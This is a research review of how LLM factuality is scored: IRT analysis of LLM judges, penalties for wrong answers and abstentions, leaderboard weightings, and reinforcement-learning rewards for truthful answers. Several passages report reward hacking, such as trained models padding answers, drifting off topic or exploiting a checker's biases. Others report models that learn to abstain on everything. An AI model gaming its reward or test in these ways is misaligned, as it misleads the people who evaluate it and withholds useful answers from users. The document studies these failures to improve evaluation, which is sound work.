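*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this with Samejima's graded response model. The quality of the text being graded takes the place of ability, and each version of the judge's prompt is treated as an item with its own discrimination and thresholds. The versions differ by small changes, such as a few typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A reliable judge should use its grades in much the same way under every version.

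Each of the seven judges had to meet two conditions. The spread of quality within each grade could vary by no more than 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to be real rather than estimation error. No judge met both on every criterion. For the correctness of chatbot answers, the criterion closest to factual accuracy, only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both, and it barely did. GPT-4o narrowly missed the first condition.

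The study also compared scales of different lengths, using ratings of how natural, coherent and engaging conversations were. With three points, between 57% and 87% of the variation in scores was real, depending on the judge and the criterion. With five points, the share rose to between 90% and 95%, and seven points gave no consistent further improvement. These criteria are matters of degree, so the result may not carry over to short factual answers, where a grader would struggle to describe five levels of correctness. A reliable judge can also be wrong, since it could make the same mistake under every version of the prompt.

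Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, measured graders against expert labels. They had 17 small language models mark students' answers to science questions. The five possible labels included correct, contradictory, and partially correct or incomplete. Their model is an extended Rasch model in which the graders take the place of the test-takers:

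P(grader *i* gives answer *j* the expert's label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢₜ)))

In this formula, θᵢ is the grader's ability, bⱼ is how hard the answer is to grade, and uᵢₜ accounts for a grader doing unusually well or badly on question *t*. When the team sorted the answers into five groups by difficulty, accuracy fell sharply in the hardest group. On one of the two datasets, Gemma 3 12B matched the experts on 16.6% of these answers and Llama 3.1 8B on 2.1%. Some drop was inevitable, because an answer counts as hard when these same graders get it wrong.

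As answers became harder to grade, the models increasingly gave the partly correct label to answers that experts had called correct, contradictory or irrelevant. They also often marked hard answers that were partly correct as fully correct. The models were using the partly correct label for doubtful cases, so it reflected their uncertainty as well as the truth of the answer. Cong and colleagues found this pattern in both datasets. Larger models may do this less, but it is a plausible risk for any grader that has no other way to express doubt.

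Strictness needs a term of its own. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the partial-credit model:

P(X = k) ∝ exp( sum over m = 1 to k of (θ − δ − α − τₘ) )

Here θ is the language model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the grader's severity, and the τₘ are the thresholds between grades. As before, the sum is zero for k = 0. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, as in the earlier three-grade example, and θ equals δ. With half credit for partly correct answers, the model scores 50% on average if the grader's severity is 0. If the severity is 1, the same answers score about 30%. A reader who didn't know the grader had changed would think the model had become much worse.

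We can estimate how strict each grader is only if their work overlaps. If one grader marks all of model A's answers and another marks all of model B's, a low score for A could mean either a strict grader or a weak model. AA-Omniscience avoids this by using one grader for every model. A grader that was equally strict with every model would lower all the scores without favouring any model, but it would still distort the published rates.

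The severity term shifts a grader's standards for every grade by the same amount, so it can't describe someone who is average overall but gives too many partial grades. Describing such a grader requires separate thresholds for each grader, as in the graded response model above. Katoch and colleagues tried their framework on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, but the results they report concern other biases. One was GPT-4's bias, as a judge, towards models from its own provider, which was large enough to turn an even contest into roughly 60 to 40.

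### Is a noisy middle grade better than none?

If graders use the partial grade inconsistently, a tester might merge it with a neighbouring grade. We can use the partial-credit model to compare the information lost by merging with the information lost through inconsistent grading. Suppose graders randomly mark a quarter of partly correct answers as correct and another quarter as incorrect, and make no other mistakes. The table shows the information per question when 58% of answers are partly correct, as in the earlier example, and when only 10% are. In both cases, the remaining answers are split evenly between correct and incorrect.

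| Grading | 58% partly correct | 10% partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three grades, no mistakes | 0.424 | 0.900 |
| Three grades, half of partly correct answers misplaced | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| Strict rule, no mistakes | 0.269 | 0.818 |
| Strict rule applied to the noisy three grades | 0.196 | 0.812 |

Merging the grades afterwards gives worse results in both columns. This follows from Samejima's proof that splitting a category never loses information, which also holds for noisy grades if the statistician knows how often graders make each mistake. Asking for only two grades from the start could help if graders then made no mistakes, but the benefit is small when many answers are partly correct and disappears when few are. Real binary graders also make mistakes, and the one that Feng and colleagues tested rejected about a fifth of correct answers.

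Random noise is therefore a weak reason to give up the partial grade, at least when there are enough data to estimate the error rates, but bias is a stronger one. Suppose one language model phrases its answers unusually, and a hesitant grader marks 5% of all its answers as partial when they are correct. Its net score would fall by 5 points, and asking more questions would not fix this. A lenient rule would restore those points, but it would also give full marks to any contradictory answers graded as partial. A strict rule would reject the contradictory answers, but it would also reject the correct ones and leave the model's accuracy 5 points too low.

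## Which scoring rules reward guessing, vagueness or silence?

A model that is unsure of a year can guess "1969", give the vaguer answer "the 1960s" or say "I don't know". Even with a perfect grader, which of these earns the most points on average depends on the scoring rule, and each earns the most under some rule that testers use.

### Why binary scoring favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They start with a binary test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model assigns an answer a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining. Every question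 has some answer that the grader would accept, so at least one answer always has a chance above zero, and abstaining is never the best choice.

Guessing raises accuracy very little when a model has almost no chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which succeeds 1 time in 365. On 1,000 such questions, guessing would add about three correct answers. The incentive to guess is much stronger when the model's best guess has, say, a 30% chance of being right. Guessing on 1,000 of those questions adds about 300 correct answers, which raise accuracy, and 700 false ones, which don't lower it.

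A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1, as in the net score, makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Testers can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for abstaining. For example, giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

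Two small OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

The older o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per wrong answer would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

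### A fix that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a developer who looked only at accuracy would adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first; otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows the results on SimpleQA for four leading models of late 2025, with and without this check.

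| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its net score, so a developer's decision to adopt it would depend on which score they used. The share of wrong answers, which is accuracy minus net score, fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Across the four models, the check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. Most users would probably accept that trade on factual questions, but accuracy reflects only the lost right answers.

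### Ten influential tests

A test that penalizes wrong answers won't change much if developers care more about other tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards, most of which they looked up in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which can also reward bluffing because such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

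The survey covers mostly reasoning, coding and following instructions, where the case against guessing is weaker. Jackson and colleagues distinguished such tasks from recalling facts when they launched AA-Omniscience. Code that might fail can still be useful because the programmer can run it to see whether it works, while a reader often can't check an invented fact. The result is more worrying for Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions ask for specialist knowledge.

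Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and reports the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, called calibration error. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly would have no calibration error if it reported 0% confidence each time, while a model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible error.

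### Telling the model how errors count

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. For the net score, the prompt could state that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1". For a test of accuracy, it could tell the model to make its best guess.

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why it matters whether the prompt states the penalty for wrong answers. If it doesn't, a bold model will do best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, so no fallible model can be best under every penalty. Developers would also argue about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust and do well under all of them. Some national exams, such as India's JEE, have long printed the penalty in their instructions.

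The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. It therefore doesn't specify whether a model should answer at 40% confidence or only at 90%.

Stating a penalty of 1 raised the net score of all four models in the SimpleQA experiment, even without the consistency check. GPT-5 went from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. Adding the check raised these scores to 30 and 26. But the models didn't adjust enough to larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

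Kalai and colleagues also report that the check stopped lowering accuracy under an open rubric. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73% when the prompt told it to guess. However, the method also changed, which weakens the comparison. With no penalty for errors, the model chose the better of its two answers when they conflicted, instead of abstaining. The result shows that a developer can adapt the method to a test that rewards guessing, but abstaining still lowers accuracy whatever the prompt says.

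Open rubrics can also hide a difference that users would notice. When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so the two small OpenAI models seem able to answer about the same number of questions correctly. But GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It made fewer errors in the original test because it abstained by default, and users who ask a chatbot an ordinary question will get the default behaviour.

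Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to normal use. It could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Setting the penalties for such a test would be hard, because expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than overstating a lift's weight limit.

The proposal also sorts every response into correct, incorrect or abstained, with no category for partly correct answers. The preprint calls this a "false trichotomy". For long answers, it suggests counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, and adds that it would be natural to consider the number of errors. It also lists hedging and leaving out details as ways to signal uncertainty, but doesn't work out how to score them.

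### When a vaguer answer pays

Kalai and colleagues' reasoning also applies when a vaguer answer earns partial credit, though they don't calculate that case. Suppose a model assigns "1969" a 40% chance of being right and "the 1960s" a 90% chance. The table shows the expected score for each answer under six rules. Throughout, "the 1960s" counts as partly correct when it is true, and abstaining scores 0.

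| Rule | "1969" | "the 1960s" | "I don't know" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no penalty | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Guess the year |
| Half credit, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | Give the decade |
| Lenient, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | Give the decade |
| No partial credit, penalty of 1 (net score) | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |
| Half credit, penalty of 1 (CRAG's human grading) | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | Give the decade |
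| Half credit, penalty of 9 | −5.00 | −0.45 | 0 | Abstain |

The strict rule rewards a guess that is more likely wrong than right. The net score rewards silence, even though the model is 90% sure of the decade. A vague answer can never beat an abstention on net score, because it earns nothing if it is true and loses a point if it is false.

The general condition is simple. Let *q* be the model's confidence in the precise answer, *v* its confidence in the vague one, *w* the partial credit and *L* the penalty. The expected scores are

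precise answer: q − L(1 − q)

vague answer: wv − L(1 − v)

The precise answer has the higher expected score when

q / v > (w + L) / (1 + L)

The left side is the chance that the year is right if the decade is right. In the example, this is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. With half credit and a penalty of 1, the right side is 75%, so the model should name the year only if that chance is above 75%. Since its confidence in the decade is 90%, its overall confidence in the year has to exceed 67.5%. Without the option of giving only the decade, 50% would have been enough.

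Rewarding the decade makes sense if it helps the user. A reader who wants to know whether a law came before or after a war may need nothing more exact, and a wrong year could mislead them. The decade is no more useful than an abstention to someone filling in a form that asks for the year, so *w* should be close to zero there.

Half credit can also lead a model to leave out useful information. A model that is 65% sure of the year still has a higher expected score under this rule if it gives only the decade. The most helpful reply would often be "in the 1960s, probably 1969". SimpleQA would mark that reply correct or incorrect depending on the year, just as it would a bare guess, so the model gains nothing by expressing its doubt.

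Giving all partly correct answers the same credit also rewards even vaguer answers. Suppose graders accept "in the twentieth century" as partly correct too, and the model is 99% sure of it. With half credit and a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the century has an expected score of 0.485, compared with 0.35 for the decade. The best strategy is then to give the vaguest answer that the grader will accept. The GRANOLA method avoids this by reducing the credit with each step down in precision. If the decade gets 0.5 and the century 0.25, their expected scores are 0.35 and about 0.24, so the decade scores higher again.

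These calculations assume that the model can estimate its own confidence and chooses answers to maximise its score. Language models do neither reliably, as the negative scores at high penalties show. The calculations still show which habits would raise a model's average score, and so which ones a developer would keep if it selected models by that score.

### What exam designers tried

Exam designers have worked on the same problem for decades. Older versions of the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so a random guess gained nothing on average. A student who could rule out one option still did better on average by guessing among the other four than by leaving the question blank, so the score mixed partial knowledge with luck.

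In 1956, Clyde Coombs, John Milholland and Frank Womer described a method that gives credit for partial knowledge directly. Students cross out the options they believe are wrong. On a question with four options, they gain 1 point for each wrong option they cross out and lose 3 for crossing out the right answer. A student who has narrowed the answer down to two options scores 2 points out of 3 by stopping there. If the two seem equally likely, crossing out one more would gain 1 point or lose 3, an average loss of 1. Crossing out an option raises the expected score only if it has a less than 25% chance of being the right answer.

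This rule encourages students to be exactly as precise as their knowledge allows. A vague answer works in a similar way, since "the 1960s" rules out every year outside the decade. But a short-answer question has no fixed list of options, so the tester must decide how much credit to give for each extra step of precision.

In 1997, Anat Ben-Simon, David Budescu and Baruch Nevo compared several ways of measuring partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests. Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued in 1993 that exams should simply count the right answers, partly because students differ in how well they judge their own chances and in what they want from the test. A timid student may leave a question blank when guessing would have helped, and so lose marks for reasons unrelated to the subject.

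Their argument applies to language models if the aim is only to measure how many facts a model has stored, because willingness to guess is then a nuisance. It is a poor argument for scoring a reliability test only by the number of right answers, because a user needs to know how a model behaves when it is unsure.

### Grades in the wrong order

A scale with more grades can still reward errors if it places answers that contain them above "I don't know." In WildBench, models respond to requests from real conversations, and a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. According to Kalai and colleagues, the grading instructions reserve 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 for a "fair" response, even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations. A grader that follows these instructions could easily give "I don't know" a 3 and an answer with invented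 details a 5.

Suppose a correct answer gets 9 points, a wrong answer 5 and an abstention 3. A model that answers with confidence *p* then has an expected score of 5 + 4p, so answering scores higher than abstaining even when the answer is certain to be wrong. This is a worse incentive than in a binary test, where a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. Kalai and colleagues based this concern on the wording of the instructions and did not measure how graders score abstentions in practice.

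The same band of 5 to 6 also covers responses with key information missing, so a model that leaves out a doubtful detail may score no better than one that makes it up. A graded scale can rank omission above error, as GAMUT does by scoring a missing point 0 and a contradicted one −2.

### When refusing everything scores well

A penalty can also make silence too attractive. On AA-Omniscience, a model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. A model that always abstained would now be far behind the leaders.

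Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that answered nothing would still score 0. A model would also need only 33% confidence, rather than 50%, for answering to raise its expected score.

It would also change some rankings. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of all its answers were incorrect. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its answers were incorrect. Haiku ranks higher with a full-point penalty, scoring roughly −6 to GPT-5's −10, but GPT-5 ranks higher with a half-point penalty, scoring roughly 14 to Haiku's 5. Which order is right for a user depends on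 how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

The hallucination rate rewards silence more strongly than the net score does, since a model that never answers has a rate of 0%. Replacing wrong answers with vague ones also lowers the rate, so readers need to check accuracy as well. For example, Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the original results but answered fewer than one question in five correctly.

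### How a leaderboard combines the figures

Many readers see only a combined score, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. Version 5.0.1 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate on the same test, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. VentureBeat reported that version 4 weighted the two equally, at 6.25% each, and the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June used 8% for accuracy and 4% for the non-hallucination rate.

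Whether a guess raises the index score depends on the weights. For example, a model might answer 50% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and abstain on the rest. Under the current weights, answering one more question would raise its index score only if its confidence were above 62.5%. Under equal weights, the threshold would have been 91%. The index therefore rewards guessing more than it did with equal weights, but this part of the index still requires more confidence than the net score does.

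The choice of formula can change which model ranks higher, as VentureBeat's figures for early 2026 show. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score, at 13, with an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10, with an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%. With equal weights, however, Claude earned about 5.3 index points from this test and Gemini about 4.1. The current weights would shrink Claude's lead to about 0.4 points.

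Because the index combines accuracy with the hallucination rate, a model can learn more answers without raising its score. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1, which had 68% correct and about 22% incorrect answers in the Artificial Analysis results, learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of them ones it now declines. Its accuracy would rise by a point, adding 0.10 to its index score. But the hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. With fewer such questions, the rate would rise from about 69% to 71% without any new errors, taking about 0.11 off the index.

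A model that answered no questions would get all 5 points for the non-hallucination rate and none for accuracy. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy.

Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, half of which tests knowledge. Artificial Analysis follows the official prompt, which asks for a confidence score, but counts only correct answers. To get the highest index score, a model would have to be cautious on AA-Omniscience and guess freely on HLE-Diamond.

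### What developers publish

Developers choose different figures for their announcements, and each rewards a different behaviour. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy, which rewards guessing, as a headline result. They credit the net score, which rewards abstaining below 50% confidence, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's recent system cards concentrate on the share of responses with an error. That figure does not reward informativeness, so short or evasive answers would improve it.

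The companies' published figures are on record, but how they affect the models is mostly inference. OpenAI writes that scoreboards based on accuracy are "motivating developers to build models that guess". Jackson and colleagues wrote at the launch of AA-Omniscience that tests without penalties give labs an incentive to have their models attempt every question. Neither offers evidence that a developer decided to do this. The SimpleQA experiment shows which method a developer would reject if it looked only at accuracy, but real developers look at many figures and hear from customers.

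OpenAI's own models are a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. The company released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on SimpleQA, and then used the comparison to argue for better tests. In its published figures, which come from a separate run, GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly.

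Google's models have changed in the direction that AA-Omniscience rewards. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88% was among the highest in early 2026, and by November, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. The change is consistent with developers responding to published scores, but it can't establish that they do, because the two figures come from different versions of the test and Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious, such as user complaints.

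People who run leaderboards expect developers to adapt their models to the scoring. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September, it gave more weight to tests with private questions "to prevent gaming". Keeping questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting a scoring rule that rewards guessing, because a model can learn to guess without having seen the questions.

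Some critics doubt that better scoring rules would change commercial products. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would soon abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. If so, companies have a reason to prefer confident answers whatever the tests reward. Open rubrics would partly address this objection, since a model that can adjust its caution could still guess for users who ask it to. Partly correct answers may help more, because a chatbot that replies "in the 1960s" instead of "I don't know" gives its user some useful information. Under the net score, however, the chatbot would gain nothing from the partial answer.

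## Does the scoring rule change what training produces?

It is hard to observe how a published score influences developers, but researchers can train a model on a score and see what changes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most experiments on factual answers use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer only with the others to the same prompt:

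advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Researchers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the reward can change the model.

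### Rewarding short answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG with two different rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward was the same except that an abstention got 0, as it does in the net score. The table shows how the models did on CRAG when they also received search results.

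| Model | Reward | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-way | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| | Binary | 53.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| | Three-way | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |

The binary reward produced the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. With the three-way reward, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with the binary reward, but the rate of wrong answers was 20 to 28 points lower. Without search results, the binary reward raised Llama's rate of wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2%.

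The advantage formula explains the difference. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. If the group also contains correct answers, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right, the same 50% threshold as for the net score.

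The three-way reward did not reduce mathematical accuracy in the one test that measured it. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Other researchers have found the three-way reward less stable. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model can start abstaining too often early in training. Once it abstains in every answer to a prompt, the rewards no longer differ, so it cannot learn to stop abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and argues that the penalty for drifting from the original model can fail too.

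*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in an attempt to reproduce KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model ended up refusing to answer when trained without a preparatory round of supervised training, or with the learning rate in the published code. Training stayed stable with the preparatory round and a suitable learning rate.

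One possible remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, sets this reward to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above 50%. The reward for abstaining also changes if the model abstains more or less often than those estimates imply.

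### Rewarding an honest confidence score

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. A confident wrong answer gets a total reward of −1, a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, and a confident correct answer gets 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports a confidence of q = p. Since p² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

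The baseline was the same model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the baseline answered 63.0% of questions correctly and the model trained with the new reward answered 62.1%. Before training, the model answered 39.7% correctly. The new reward made the model's stated confidence match its accuracy far better, with a calibration error of 0.03 against the baseline's 0.37. On six other tests, training on correctness alone raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. Average accuracy on those tests was 56.2% with the new reward and 53.9% with the baseline.

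This reward didn't reduce the number of wrong answers, but it made them easier to recognise, which helps only if the user sees the confidence score. The study doesn't report how the reward affected abstention or length.

### Rewarding the share of true claims

For long answers, the obvious reward is the share of claims that are true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model could exploit this reward by writing less or drifting off the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

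They therefore combined three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

*F* is the number of claims that a web search supports, and *T* is the total number of claims. *J* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first on selected examples of its own answers and then with this reward. The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a rate below 50% suggests the answers became less helpful.

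| Reward terms | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
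| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores gave the least helpful answers. Rewarding detail without also rewarding relevance raised both the share and the number of supported claims, partly because the model added general truths that had little to do with the question. The main model in the study uses no detail term (λ = 0). It still made more supported claims than the original, perhaps because the 1 in the denominator favours longer answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.50 and one with twenty true claims scores 0.95, whereas both would score 1 without the added 1.

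### Rewarding only error-free answers

An all-or-nothing reward, like a response-level error rate, is hard to improve by padding answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an answer 1 point if a language model found nothing in it that contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a continuous reward, the share of claims that the documents support. The results below are for Qwen3 8B. The AlpacaEval test uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to everyday instructions.

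| Measure | Original | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of general ability | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The pattern was similar for the smaller Qwen3 4B, where false claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 46.9% under the continuous reward and to 37.7% under the all-or-nothing reward.

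In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the model abstained on 55.2% of questions after training, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts from the model.

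The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the continuous reward had no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that answers became less helpful without one. Second, the two rewards treat unverified claims differently. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict lowers the continuous score but passes the all-or-nothing check, which fails an answer only if the documents contradict some part of it.

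Chen, Asai and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. A continuous reward based on contradicted claims made answers less relevant, and a 0–10 rating from the same checking model led the trained model to exploit the checker's stylistic biases. They also tried a pass mark of 0.5 on the original continuous score, which still lowered answer quality. But that rule passes an answer that is half false, so this result doesn't show what a strict claim-based reward would do.

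### Short, safe and padded answers

Four invented answers show what each reward encourages. The continuous reward here is F / (T + 1).

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with two errors | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The same, plus 20 obvious truths | 38 | 2 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Short and safe | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Detailed, without errors | 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

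Padding raises only the continuous reward. But the all-or-nothing reward gives the short answer full marks, so a model gains nothing by writing the detailed one. Shorter answers are also much more likely to be entirely correct. At the earlier example's error rate of 5% per claim, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, compared with 36% for one with 20.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model wrote brief, uninformative answers. They prevented this with a stronger penalty, and also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

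Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found much more damage from an all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3 4B and a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, giving an answer 1 point only if it had no unsupported or contradicted sentences. They compared this with rewards that included coverage, which measures how fully an answer includes the points on the question's checklist. Their combined reward weighted the error-free check at 0.5, coverage at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1, so an answer with one error could still earn up to half the marks.

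| Model | Reward | Error-free answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| | Error-free only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| | Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| | Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | Original model | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
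| | Error-free only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| | Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |
| | Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of error-free answers, but it reduced coverage and cut the creative-writing win rate by about half or more. Only the combined reward improved on both original models on every measure except the number of claims. One likely reason for the conflict with Chen, Asai and colleagues is that Wang and colleagues also counted unsupported sentences as failures, so it was often safer to leave a point out.

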